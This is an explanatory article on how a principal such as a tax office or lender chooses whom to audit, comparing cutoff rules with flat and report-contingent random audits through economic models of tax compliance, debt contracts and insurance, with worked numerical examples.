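# Fixed cutoffs or random selection: how to choose what to audit

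## Audits, reports and three ways of choosing whom to check

A tax office receives far more returns than it can check, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to audit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in fiscal year 2025 (IRS, 2026). In the same year it closed 497,621 audits of returns of every kind, including those of businesses, according to *Compliance presence*, the enforcement chapter of its annual statistics. By the end of that year, it had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for tax years 2015 through 2023, as reported by Big Ideas for Small Business, a website for business owners. The rate was once much higher. *Tax Compliance*, a survey of the economics of the subject by Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), puts it at 4.75% in 1965 and 0.8% in 1990. The IRS started 30% fewer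 individual audits in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, which its inspector general attributes partly to staff cuts, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The office could check every return on one side of a known cutoff, such as every return that reports less than a certain income, and no others. It could also choose returns at random. Economists have compared these two policies since the 1980s, mostly for taxes, but an insurer that can verify only some of its customers' claims faces the same choice.

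Economists call the tax office the principal and the taxpayer the agent. The principal wants honest reports and can pay to check them. The agent knows his own income, reports a figure to the office, and may gain by reporting too little. An audit is a costly check that, in the basic models, reveals his true income without error. If it turns up hidden income, he pays the missing tax and a penalty. An audit rule is incentive compatible when no agent gains by misreporting under it. Economists also usually assume limited liability, which means the principal cannot make an agent pay more than he has.

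Before choosing whom to audit, the office can sort taxpayers by information from outside their reports, such as occupation or source of income. An audit class is a group of taxpayers who look alike on these signals and share one audit rule. Sorting matters because some groups have much more room to cheat than others. Andreoni and colleagues report that in 1988 the average US household understated its tax by $289, compared with $1,058 for households with farm income and $827 for those with income from a sole proprietorship. The rest of this section applies within a single class.

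### Three rules

Suppose the office receives 1,000 returns from one audit class and can pay for 200 audits.

Under a flat random rule, every return faces the same probability of an audit, whatever income it reports. Here the probability is 20%.

Under a cutoff rule, the office audits every return that reports less than a fixed cutoff, and no others. If 200 returns fall below the cutoff, auditing them uses up the budget. A taxpayer who knows the cutoff knows before he files whether a given figure will lead to an audit.

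Under a report-contingent random rule, the probability of an audit depends on the report and may lie strictly between 0 and 1. The office might audit half of the 300 lowest reports, a tenth of the next 500 and none of the top 200, which also comes to 200 audits. A taxpayer who knows this rule knows the probability of an audit for each figure he could report, but not whether he will be audited.

If *x* is the reported income and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an audit, the flat rule keeps *p*(*x*) constant and the cutoff rule drops it from 1 to 0 at the cutoff. Both are special cases of a rule in which the probability can depend on the report in any way. A principal who can choose any *p*(*x*) and bind himself to it in advance, which economists call commitment, can therefore do at least as well as with the better of the two simple rules. The questions for the theory are when the extra freedom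 benefits him and whether the gain justifies a rule that is harder to explain and run.

Writers use "random audit" for both the first and the third of these rules, which causes a good deal of apparent disagreement. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, found that cutoff rules weakly dominate random audit rules, meaning that a cutoff never does worse and sometimes does better. Their random rule is the flat one, in which the audit probability does not depend on the report. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a principal who wants a payment from an agent of unknown wealth and who may set the audit probability separately for each level of wealth. The efficient schemes in their model involve "stochastic auditing", with probabilities that fall as wealth rises. The two results can both hold because the audit probabilities in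 these efficient schemes depend on the report. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, still use the phrase in this second sense, writing of "targeted random audits" for a scheme in which the audits depend on what agents report and on a cutoff.

The meaning of "cutoff" also varies. Andreoni and colleagues use "cut-off" rule to mean a policy that audits reports below a threshold with a probability just high enough to keep the people there honest, and never audits reports above it. By the definitions used here, that is a report-contingent random rule with a single step. Reinganum and Wilde's cutoff rule audits every low report. Engineering & Science (1986), Caltech's magazine, explained their scheme to general readers this way, saying that people with incomes below the line have to tell the truth because they are certain to be audited.

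### When cheating does not pay

A taxpayer earns 100 and owes tax at 25%. He reports 60. If no audit comes, he keeps 10 that he should have paid. If an audit does come, he hands over the 10 and a penalty of 40. Compared with honest reporting he is then 40 worse off, since the 10 was never his to keep. (Counting the back tax as part of the loss is an easy slip, and it makes the required audit rate look lower than it is.)

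Write *G* for his gain if he escapes, *L* for his loss if he does not, and *p* for the probability of an audit. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*, or equally when *p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the lowest audit probability that deters him is 10/50, or 20%. At that rate, the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × 40 = 8 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so he gains nothing on average. If the office audits only one return in ten, the expected gain is 9 and the expected loss is 4, so he gains 5 on average.

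Under the formula, raising the loss from 40 to 990 lowers the required audit rate from 20% to 1%, which would spare the office nineteen of every twenty audits. Limited liability rules this out for a taxpayer who has only 40, because he cannot lose 990, so the office must keep auditing at 20%. Andreoni and colleagues cite equity as well as bankruptcy as reasons why governments set penalties below the level the formula implies. If penalties had no ceiling, the choice of audit rule would hardly matter, because a tiny chance of ruin would keep everybody honest under any lottery.

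Actual penalties are low. If the penalty for tax evasion is a multiple *f* of the tax evaded, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *f*). Slemrod (2018), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, gives the reverse form, that evasion has a positive expected value whenever *p*(1 + *f*) is less than 1. The worked example has *f* = 4. According to Andreoni and colleagues, US civil penalties are typically 20% of the underpayment for faults such as negligence and up to 75% for fraud. At those rates, the formula requires audit probabilities of 83% and 57%. The IRS audits well under 1% of individual returns, yet its own estimate for 1992, quoted in the same survey, is that taxpayers reported 91.7% of the income they should have reported.

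Reports from employers and banks explain part of the gap. They already give the office figures on about three quarters of all income, and the *p* in the formula is the probability that the office detects the cheating by any means. Slemrod puts this probability close to one for unreported wages in most countries, and generally much lower for self-employment income. He also points out that taxpayers respond to the probability they perceive, which may be quite different from the true one. Andreoni and colleagues also mention fear of stigma, and accept that some of the honesty may have causes nobody has found.

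This way of reasoning about offences goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. Becker applied his analysis to tax evasion as well as murder and traffic violations. He asked how much enforcement is worth paying for or, put another way, how many offences a society should permit.

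Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo turned the idea into a model of tax evasion in 1972. Their taxpayer has income *y*, faces a tax rate *t*, and chooses an amount *z* to hide. In the form that Slemrod uses, he picks the *z* that makes his expected utility as large as possible:

(1 − *p*) × *U*(*y*(1 − *t*) + *tz*) + *p* × *U*(*y*(1 − *t*) − *ftz*).

The first term is his utility if he is not audited and keeps the tax on the hidden income. The second is his utility if he is audited and pays the penalty. Hiding income is like making a risky investment. A taxpayer who dislikes risk hides less than one who does not mind it, but both start cheating at the same point. Andreoni and colleagues note that he will hide some amount, perhaps very small, whenever the gamble has a positive expected value. Cheating stops altogether only when the deterrence condition holds.

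In this model *p* is a fixed number. A taxpayer who earns 100 faces the same chance of an audit whether he reports 90 or 10, which is the flat random rule. Andreoni and colleagues consider this a weakness, since the IRS does not select at random and the chance of an audit probably depends on the income reported. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) observe that the model also helps little in explaining what people do after an audit. It leaves out the decision that matters most for choosing whom to check, which is how the principal should vary *p* with the report. If *p* varies, the condition must hold separately for each lie, using the audit probability for the false figure. Under a cutoff rule, a lie is certain to fail if the reported figure is below the cutoff and carries no risk otherwise.

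### Deterring cheating and measuring it

A tax office may randomly pick which returns to audit, either to deter cheating or to find out how much cheating there is.

Deterrence depends on what people expect before they file. Alm, Jackson and McKee distinguish the direct effect of audits on the people audited from the indirect effect on everyone else, and the indirect effect may be larger. They cite an econometric study of US state-level data for 1977 to 1986 in which each dollar that audits brought in was associated with another six dollars of revenue. For audits to deter, taxpayers have to know, or at least suspect, that they may be audited, and the audit rate has to be high enough to satisfy the condition above. To give each of 162.8 million individual returns a 20% chance of an audit, the IRS would have to carry out about 32.6 million audits a year, some 65 times the number it closed in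 2025.

Estimation needs far fewer audits. If 40% of taxpayers underpay, a random sample of 1,000 returns will estimate that share to within about three percentage points, and it makes almost no difference whether the sample comes from a million returns or a hundred million. Taxpayers don't need to know about the sample beforehand, but every return must have a known chance of selection above zero. A flat random rule meets that requirement. A report-contingent rule also works if it gives every return some chance of being audited and the analyst gives more weight to the returns that were less likely to be selected. A cutoff rule fails because it produces no audit results for returns on one side of the cutoff.

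The IRS's Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program intensively audited a stratified random sample of returns to estimate compliance. In its 1988 round, according to Andreoni and colleagues, about 40% of households had underpaid, 53% had paid correctly and 7% had overpaid. The average random audit led to $289 in extra tax, while ordinary audits, which the IRS targets at suspicious returns, brought in more than $5,500 each. Treating the ordinary audits as a representative sample would therefore have overstated the average shortfall about nineteen times over. The IRS also used the random results to build the secret formula that scores returns for likely errors, which makes the targeted audits possible. The program's successor, the National Research Program, does the same work today. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, objects to the burden it places on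 honest people whose returns are selected.

Auditors still miss errors when they choose whom to check at random. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the IRS applies a statistical correction for undetected cheating to its random-audit data. The correction raises the IRS's estimate of the tax that individuals fail to pay by underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so almost half of the final figure comes from the correction rather than from audit findings. An audit that finds only half of what people hide also deters them less than the formula assumes.

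One study can measure both evasion and deterrence if its design separates the two. In Denmark, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez studied a sample of tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The audits measured how much people had evaded. The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers, and measured deterrence by comparing the reporting of those who received a letter with that of those who did not.

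Theory can show which rule is cheapest under given assumptions about what agents want and what penalties the principal can impose. Laboratory experiments can test whether people playing for small sums of money respond to the rules as the theory assumes. Field data can show how real taxpayers reacted to the audits and threats that agencies used, but they seldom show how taxpayers would react to a rule that no agency has tried. Experiments on AI systems can show how particular models behave under particular checks, but this is weak evidence about people.

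## Theory: when a fixed cutoff is the cheapest rule

The economic case for a fixed cutoff began with loans. A borrower usually promises a fixed sum, however well his business does, and pays less only if he defaults. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?*, calls this the striking feature of debt contracts. It is puzzling because the two sides could often share the risk better if the payment rose and fell with the borrower's profits. Lacker attributes the fixed sum to borrowers' ability to hide what they have, which limits how far a repayment can depend on it.

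Townsend (1979) had already built a model on this idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. Economists now use "costly state verification" for any model in which the principal can learn the agent's private information only by paying for an audit.

### How a costly check leads to debt

In Townsend's model, a borrower will receive a cash flow *y*. The borrower and the lender both know how likely each value of *y* is, but only the borrower will see the actual value. The lender can learn it through verification, which is always accurate but uses resources. The lender is the principal, the borrower is the agent, and verification is the audit.

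The borrower and the lender sign a contract before the cash flow arrives. For each value of *y*, the contract sets a payment and states whether the lender will verify. The borrower sees *y* and then announces whether there will be verification. If there is, the lender learns *y* and receives the agreed payment. If not, the lender cannot tell one cash flow from another, and the borrower can make any payment the contract allows for an unverified cash flow.

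If the payment without verification depends on the cash flow the borrower reports, he will report one that requires the smallest payment. Suppose the contract asks for 40 when an unverified cash flow is 80, and for 50 when it is 100. A borrower with 100 will report 80 and pay 40, and the lender never receives the extra 10. The payment without verification therefore has to be a single fixed amount, *R*.

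The borrower must also be willing to ask for verification when the contract calls for it. He pays for verification in this model, so he will ask only if its cost plus the payment afterwards is less than *R*. Townsend proves that a borrower keeps to the contract exactly when it meets these two conditions. Any contract that breaks them leads to the same outcome as some contract that meets them, so Townsend needs to consider only contracts that meet them.

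That leaves the choice of which cash flows to verify. Verification allows the borrower to pay less than *R*, and because he dislikes risk, he values this relief most when his cash flow is lowest. Townsend shows that under the best contract the lender verifies every cash flow below some cutoff and none above it. He proves this when the verification cost depends on the amount of relief, and also when the cost is fixed and the lender is risk neutral, meaning the lender cares only about the average payment. Both proofs assume that the lender verifies a given cash flow either always or never.

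The resulting contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower either pays *R* or declares that he can't and opens his books. The same contract can be read as insurance with a deductible. The policyholder bears small losses himself and files a claim only when the loss is large, and the insurer checks each claim. In one of Townsend's examples, the cutoff depends on the share of each insurance payment that verification uses up. If the share is zero, the insurer checks every loss and covers it in full. As the share approaches one, both the checks and the insurance disappear.

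The saving comes from making checks depend on what the borrower announces. Townsend notes that if the parties had to decide on verification before they knew the outcome, one would insure the other completely or not at all. He also argues that shares need more checking than debt, because an outsider with a claim to a fraction of the profits has to verify what they were.

In *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed that the best incentive-compatible contract for a firm borrowing to invest is the standard debt contract. The firm owes a fixed repayment, and if it cannot pay, the lender verifies its cash flow and takes everything it has. The firm never invests more than it would if the lender could see the cash flow for free, and it invests strictly less whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy.

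Taking everything from a borrower who defaults reduces the number of checks a lender has to make. Suppose the cash flow is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, and so on up to 100, and verification costs the lender 5. The lender will make the loan if he can expect 26 after paying for verification. If he takes everything in a default, a fixed repayment of 30 is enough, and he has to verify only cash flows of 10 and 20. If he took only half, he would have to ask for 35, and a borrower with 30 would default as well. He would then have to verify three of the ten possible cash flows instead of two, and the borrower would pay for the extra checks through a higher average repayment.

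### Why a chance of a check is not enough

Suppose the repayment is still 30 but the borrower has only 20. If he reports honestly, he hands over the 20 and has nothing left. If he reports 10, he hands over 10 and keeps the other 10 unless the lender verifies. If the lender verifies, he loses the hidden 10 and has nothing left, just as if he had been honest. He will therefore lie at any audit probability below 1.

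In the deterrence condition *p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*), the borrower's gain *G* is 10 and his loss *L* is zero, so *p* must be at least 1. The same holds if he understates only slightly and claims 19. His attitude to risk doesn't matter, because lying never leaves him worse off than honesty. A bigger fine wouldn't matter either, because under limited liability the lender couldn't collect it.

The lender has to check with certainty because of the borrowers in trouble. A borrower with 100 keeps 70 if he is honest and loses it if the lender catches him in a lie, so a moderate chance of verification would keep him honest. A borrower with 20 doesn't have that much to lose, so the same chance would not be enough to deter him from lying.

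The shaving argument proves that a lender who takes everything in a default cannot replace guaranteed checks with a lottery, but it leaves open whether taking everything is still the best policy once lotteries are available. If an honest defaulter kept something, he would have something to lose, and a chance of a check might be enough to keep him honest. Townsend's borrower can be in this position, because he ends up with the same positive amount after every verification when verification has a fixed cost and the lender is risk neutral. The shaving argument therefore does not show that verification must be certain in Townsend's model, which simply assumes it. Townsend shows that random verification can do better, and accepts that this weakens his case for the fixed cutoff.

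### From debts to taxes

Andreoni and colleagues credit Reinganum and Wilde's 1985 paper, which cites Townsend, with bringing the cutoff rule into research on tax compliance. In the paper's model, the tax office commits to its audit rule before the taxpayer reports his income.

*Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* finds that cutoff rules weakly dominate random ones. Its stronger finding is that when taxes and fines are lump sums, meaning amounts that do not vary with income, cutoff rules are the cheapest policies that make people report truthfully.

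Reinganum and Wilde compare the cutoff with "the standard random audit policy", which at the time almost certainly meant giving every taxpayer the same chance of an audit. In *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (1984), Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde point out that none of the earlier models they review made the chance of an audit depend on the income a taxpayer currently reports. In *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986), they complain that existing theory at best has the IRS audit all taxpayers with the same frequency.

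Rablen (2012), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, interprets the comparison the same way, contrasting rules that use reported income with a flat rule that audits everyone with the same probability. He adds that no rule beats the flat one when all taxpayers have the same income, as they do in his own model. The cutoff's advantage thus comes from using the returns to choose whom to audit, and it disappears when incomes don't differ. Cutoff rules can dominate flat rules only weakly in any case, because auditing everybody and auditing nobody are each both a flat rule and a cutoff rule.

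The shaving argument probably explains the stronger finding, because a lump-sum tax is much like a debt. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, the 1986 magazine article about this research, explains that the models do not allow taxes and fines together to exceed a taxpayer's income. Suppose the tax is 30 and ten taxpayers earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If the two who earn less than 30 hand over all they have, the one with 20 is in the same position as the borrower with 20, and he has an incentive to shave his report unless an audit is certain.

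Exempting the poorest two would not remove the problem. The taxpayer with 30 would still have nothing left after an honest report, so he would underreport at any audit probability below 1. This rules out lotteries whose odds depend on the report as well as flat ones. To keep everyone honest under a flat rule, the office would have to audit all ten.

Taxpayers above the cutoff have no motive to lie because they all pay the same lump-sum tax. A taxpayer with 100 pays 30 whether he reports 100 or 30, so the office loses nothing by not auditing him. If the tax rose with income, he would save money by reporting the cutoff. The Caltech article describes this version, in which people with high incomes report only the cutoff without fear of discovery. The rule then prevents large lies but not smaller ones.

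### Audits that recover nothing

Under the cutoff rule, the office audits only honest people. In the example with ten taxpayers, it audits the two who report less than 30, and both have told the truth. If an audit costs 5, the office spends 10 and recovers nothing. An accountant who compared the cost of the audits with the money they recovered would recommend stopping them.

If the office stopped the audits and taxpayers knew it, all ten could report 10 and pay 10 each, and revenue would fall from 270 to 100. The two audits protect 170 of revenue, of which 160 comes from people the office never audits. Similarly, each time the lender in the debt model verifies, he finds that the borrower really is as poor as he said, but without the checks other borrowers would claim to be poor too.

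The Caltech article concedes that the audit costs are wasted in one sense, but adds that the office must carry out its threat in order to keep people with high incomes from seriously underreporting. Recovered tax is therefore a poor measure of how well a cutoff rule works. Audits under a perfectly effective cutoff would recover nothing, but so would audits of a group where nobody ever wanted to cheat, which really would be a waste. An agency can't tell these situations apart from recoveries alone, because it would have to know what people would report without the threat of an audit.

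### What the result depends on

The shaver risks nothing by lying because liability is limited. The result also requires purely financial penalties, because a threat of prison would give even a penniless borrower something to lose. Border and Sobel explicitly rule out such threats and allow only monetary incentives. In the United States, willful tax evasion can bring up to five years in prison, according to Andreoni and colleagues, but the IRS seldom imposes even civil penalties. In fiscal 1995, only 4.1% of taxpayers whose returns it reassessed after an audit received any penalty for fraud, negligence or similar faults.

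The audits are certain because the tax is a lump sum. Andreoni and colleagues consider the case where the tax and the penalty are both proportional, taxpayers are risk neutral and the office has a fixed audit budget. Under some further conditions, a single cutoff still brings in the most revenue, but the office needs to audit reports below it only with probability 1/(1 + *f*), the deterrence threshold for a proportional penalty. At a tax rate of 25%, an honest person keeps three quarters of his income. Shaving would now put part of that at risk, so a lottery can deter it.

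In this version, everyone above the cutoff reports exactly the cutoff and pays the same tax, which makes the tax more regressive within the audit class. If the office audits even slightly less often below the cutoff to spread its audits more widely, so that the probability falls below 1/(1 + *f*), everyone there prefers to report the lowest possible income. The office could instead keep the full probability for very low reports and add a band with a lower probability just under the cutoff. Everyone whose income falls in the band would report its bottom edge, and so would some people who used to report the cutoff. According to Andreoni and colleagues, such changes usually reduce revenue. The use of a cutoff is thus a more robust result than the certainty of audits below it. Border and Sobel's random audits arise in a model where the principal can also choose how payments rise with wealth and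 give rebates after an audit.

The cutoff rule can fail when audits are imperfect. Suppose an audit uncovers only half of what a borrower hides. The borrower with 20 who reports 10 now keeps 5 even if the lender is certain to audit him, while he would still keep nothing if he reported honestly. No audit probability can deter him, so the cutoff rule no longer makes him report honestly.

Rablen works out the tax version, in which an audit detects a fraction *q* of the undeclared tax. The taxpayer then pays a multiple of the detected tax, which covers both the tax and the penalty. If *q* times this multiple is less than 1, cheating is profitable even for someone who is audited. Rablen puts the multiple at no more than two in the United States and Britain, so an audit that found less than half of the missing tax would leave the cheat better off in either country. The IRS's large correction for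 undetected cheating suggests that this is a realistic worry. Auditors may also find hidden income where there is none. Under a cutoff rule that works, every such mistake falls on an honest person, because only honest people are below the cutoff.

The threat of an audit is believable only if the office has committed to carrying it out. Once the reports are in, the office would save money by dropping audits that it expects will find nothing, and Graetz and colleagues argue that taxpayers will foresee this and ignore the announcement. In Townsend's model, the borrower triggers the verification himself, under a contract that both sides have already signed. Tax offices seldom have anything so automatic. The closest equivalent in the Caltech article is the computer program that compares tax returns with employers' wage reports. A taxpayer who reports a lower wage than his employer did knows that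 the program will flag his return, so each taxpayer's cutoff for wages is the figure his employer reported.

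## Theory: when random audits do better than a cutoff

A cutoff rule suits a principal who wants the same amount from everyone who can pay it. If he wants more from the rich than from the poor, he can often collect it with fewer audits by choosing at random which low reports to audit.

### Two incomes

Suppose everyone in an audit class earns either 20 or 100, and the tax office wants to collect 20 from the poor and 50 from the rich. A rich taxpayer saves 30 if he reports 20 and escapes an audit. If the office audits him, it takes everything he has, so he loses the 50 he would have kept by being honest. The deterrence condition from the first section gives an audit probability of 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. At that rate, a rich taxpayer who lies expects to lose 0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 20 = 50, which is what he owes.

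An office that does not use lotteries must audit either every report of 20 or none of them. If it audits none, all the rich will report 20, so it has to audit every such report. With 500 of these reports, the office would do 500 audits under the cutoff rule and about 188 under the lottery, and it would collect the same revenue either way.

The shaving argument for auditing with certainty does not apply here. The poor taxpayer has nothing left after an honest report, but he cannot report a lower income, and the rich taxpayer has 50 to lose. In practice, some people will have incomes between 20 and 100, and some of them could shave their reports, so the example does not show that a lottery works in general.

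### Payments that rise with wealth

Border and Sobel solved the general problem for a principal and an agent who are both risk neutral. The principal sets one payment before any audit and another after it, and he cannot make a net payment to the agent. In the efficient schemes, the payment before an audit rises with wealth while the audit probability falls, and an audit generally leads to a rebate.

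The rebate is a cheap way to reward honesty because the office pays it only after an audit confirms the report, so a liar can't collect it. Lowering the tax for everyone who reported 40 would also help honest people with 40, but it would give people with 100 more reason to report 40.

An earlier version, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (Border and Sobel, 1985), is explicitly about the IRS and calls these payments "rebates for telling the truth". It also describes a theory of optimal plundering, which is relevant because the model doesn't require the principal to have a right to the money.

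Formulas for the audit probabilities appear in Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*. A rule is efficient in their sense if no other rule collects at least as much from every agent and audits each of them no more often, with an improvement somewhere. The formulas use these symbols:

- *x* is the agent's true income, and *y* is the income he reports. He backs his report by handing over *y* in advance, so he cannot report more than he has.
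- *λ*(*x*) is the average amount the principal collects from an honest agent with income *x*, after any refund.
- *τ* is the money of his own that the principal can add to a refund.
- *a*(*y*) is the probability that he audits a report of *y*.

If an audit shows that the agent held something back, the principal takes everything. Under an efficient rule, *λ* never falls as income rises, never becomes steeper and never exceeds income, and the agent with the lowest possible income pays all of it. The audit probability is then the larger of two numbers, *α*(*y*) and *β*(*y*):

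*α*(*y*) = the highest value of (*λ*(*x*) − *y*) / (*x* − *y*) for any income *x* above *y*

*β*(*y*) = the highest value of (*λ*(*x*) − *λ*(*y*)) / (*x* + *τ*) for any income *x* of at least *y*

Negative values count as zero, and both numbers are zero at the highest income.

The first formula applies when the principal gives no refund without an audit. If the principal audits with probability *a*, an agent with income *x* who reports *y* loses *x* when audited and *y* otherwise, so on average he loses *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*. He has no reason to lie if this average is at least *λ*(*x*), and solving for *a* gives *α*. In the example with two incomes, the formula gives (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5%.

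The second formula, *β*, applies once the refund after an audit has reached its limit, which is everything the agent handed over plus *τ*. The principal must then also return some money without an audit, or the honest agent would pay more than *λ*(*y*). A liar can collect the refund paid without an audit, so his average loss becomes *ax* + *λ*(*y*) + *aτ*. Setting this equal to *λ*(*x*) gives *β*. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that *α* sets the audit probability for low reports and *β* for high ones.

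They also find that an efficient rule audits some reports at random unless the payment schedule *λ*(*x*) is the smaller of *x* and some constant. In that case, poor agents pay everything and all others pay the same fixed sum, as in a debt contract, and the audits follow a cutoff at the constant.

This fits the results for debt and lump-sum taxes. A lottery can save audits only if the principal is also willing to change what people pay, so it cannot save any if he insists on debt payments.

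### A range of incomes

Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and *τ* is zero. The office wants to collect *λ*(*x*) = 20 + 0.375(*x* − 20), which again takes 20 from the poorest and 50 from the richest. Average revenue is 35.

The person with 100 is hardest to deter, so both formulas give their highest value for that person. For reports up to about 33.3, the audit probability is (50 − *y*) / (100 − *y*). For higher reports, it is 0.375 × (100 − *y*) / 100. The table shows what honest taxpayers pay under this rule.

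| Income | Average payment | Audit probability | Payment if audited | Payment if not audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 37.5% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 23.8 | 28.6% | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 27.5 | 22.5% | 0 | 35.5 |
| 60 | 35.0 | 15.0% | 0 | 41.2 |
| 80 | 42.5 | 7.5% | 0 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0% | – | 50.0 |

The audit probability averages 15.7% over all incomes. A cutoff rule that raises the same 35 takes everything from people with less than about 36.75 and collects 36.75 from everyone else. It audits everyone below that cutoff, or 20.9% of taxpayers. The lottery therefore requires a quarter fewer audits.

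Taxpayers who underreport now risk a loss, because the office lets everyone with more than 20 keep something. A taxpayer with 21 owes 20.375 on average and keeps 0.625. If he reports 20, he gains 0.375 if he isn't audited and loses 0.625 if he is, so an audit probability of 37.5% is just enough to deter him.

People with incomes between 20 and about 64.7 pay less on average under the lottery than under the cutoff, and people with higher incomes pay more. Part of the difference in audits therefore comes from the different tax, and an office that had to keep the debt-like payments could not obtain that part.

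The straight line is only one possible schedule, and another might raise 35 with even fewer audits. The formulas give the fewest audits for a chosen *λ*, but the best *λ* depends on how many people have each income, which Kattwinkel and Preusser leave open.

Audit probabilities slope down in this way only when the principal is free to set payments and rebates. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) takes the tax schedule as fixed by law. The best policy is then a lottery with a single step, as it was for proportional taxes. The IRS chooses which reports to police, audits those with the lowest probability that deters evasion, and does not audit the rest.

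### Agents who dislike risk

The taxpayer with 40 in the table pays nothing if the office audits him and 35.5 if it does not. A risk-neutral person cares only that he pays 27.5 on average, but most people would dislike the uncertainty. Random audits might therefore seem unattractive when agents dislike risk.

In 1989, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png modeled a principal who wants to redistribute income among taxpayers, or to insure people against losses, and can observe anyone's income at a cost. They showed that in very general circumstances the principal should audit some reports randomly and reward audited people found to have told the truth.

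A principal who cares about the welfare of risk-averse people will leave the poorest something to live on, because money matters most to people when they have little. Like Townsend's borrower, they then have something to lose by lying, so the principal can audit low reports at random, with a probability slightly below one, without tempting anyone to lie. This saves on audits and leaves nobody worse off.

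Suppose the office audits a fifth of all low reports, and an honest person who files one pays 4 whether or not it audits him. The office could instead reward honesty by charging 5 for a low report it doesn't audit and nothing for one that an audit shows to be honest. The honest person would still pay 4 on average, but a liar who escapes an audit would pay 5 instead of 4, which makes lying less attractive.

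The honest person bears some risk as a result, so the office should not make the reward too large. But someone who starts with no risk hardly minds a tiny gamble, while even a tiny increase in the payment without an audit makes lying less profitable. Some reward is therefore worthwhile even when people dislike risk, although its best size will usually be smaller than in the table.

Risk aversion complicates the shape of the rule. Mookherjee and Png asked whether taxes, audit probabilities and income after tax should all move steadily with income, as Border and Sobel's payments and audit probabilities do. The answer is not obvious because people at different incomes may react differently to the same gamble. Changing the audit probabilities could therefore change whether a particular report mainly tempts the rich or people in the middle.

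The steady pattern does not always hold in insurance. In *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, Fagart and Picard (1999) first consider policyholders whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with their wealth. The best policy pays nothing until the damage exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, the insurer pays for all further damage if he has verified the claim. If he has not, he pays that amount minus an additional deductible, which shrinks towards zero as the damage becomes very large. The higher payment after verification is the same kind of reward for honesty that Mookherjee and Png found.

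The pattern can change if people mind a given gamble less as they become richer, which economists usually consider more realistic. Fagart and Picard find that it may then be best to pay something on small claims too, under a schedule in which payments do not always rise with the damage. An insurer would have trouble explaining to customers why a slightly larger loss can lead to a smaller payment.

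### How much a lottery saves

In the example with a range of incomes, the lottery needs a quarter fewer audits than the cutoff, but this may not save much money. If an audit costs 5, auditing costs 0.78 per taxpayer under the lottery and 1.05 under the cutoff. The difference of 0.26 is less than 1% of the 35 that the office collects. If an audit cost 50, the difference would be ten times as large.

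Some economists thought the theoretical gain might be far greater. Snyder (1999) reports in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing* that Mookherjee and Png postulated that a principal who audits risk-neutral agents at random could get as close as he liked to the outcome he would get with free, full information, which would make the problem of hidden information trivial. Border and Sobel had found a related difficulty, an example in which the principal's revenue can get arbitrarily close to an upper limit but no feasible contract reaches it. Snyder notes that such worries had kept economists away from models with risk-neutral agents and unlimited rewards.

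Snyder shows that when limited liability rules out enormous punishments, a principal cannot instead rely on very rare audits and an enormous reward for anyone an audit proves honest. An agent can always claim the lowest possible return, and if audits are rare enough, he will almost certainly pay no more than that amount.

The proof gives a minimum audit probability. Suppose the principal must raise *K* on average from agents whose average income is *M*. An agent with income *x* who reports *y* loses *x* if the principal audits him, and at most *y* if he does not. His average loss is therefore at most *a*(*y*)*x* + *y*, and the principal cannot collect more than this from him without making the lie worthwhile. Averaged over all agents, *K* can be at most *a*(*y*)*M* + *y*, which means that

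*a*(*y*) ≥ (*K* − *y*) / *M*.

With incomes between 20 and 100, the office raises 35 from an average income of 60. It must therefore audit a report of 20 with a probability of at least 25%, however large its rewards are. Kattwinkel and Preusser's formulas show how much rewards could reduce auditing under the payment schedule in the table. As *τ* grows without limit, *β* disappears and the average audit probability falls from 15.7% towards a lower bound of 8.1%.

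Snyder's result limits how close a principal can get to the surplus he would have with free information. It doesn't measure how much he gains over a cutoff, but Snyder's example can be extended to do that. In the example, a project costs *K* and its return is spread evenly between 0 and *H*. If an audit costs *b*, the surplus is at least *bK*²/*H*² lower than with free information. If *H* is 100, *K* is 35 and *b* is 5, the project would earn 50 on average with free information and cost 35, leaving a surplus of 15. Random audits would reduce that surplus by at least 0.61.

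Under a standard debt contract, the borrower would owe 50. He would default half the time, so audits would cost 2.5 on average and leave a surplus of 12.5. So no lottery can save more than 1.89.

Suppose the lender instead took about 74% of the return, whatever it was, and audited according to Kattwinkel and Preusser's formulas with no outside funds. He would audit 42.5% of reports instead of 50% and save 0.37. The best lottery thus adds between 3% and 15% to the surplus under debt in this example. The upper figure is too high, because Snyder shows that the loss from hidden information is strictly greater than his bound when all returns in the range are possible.

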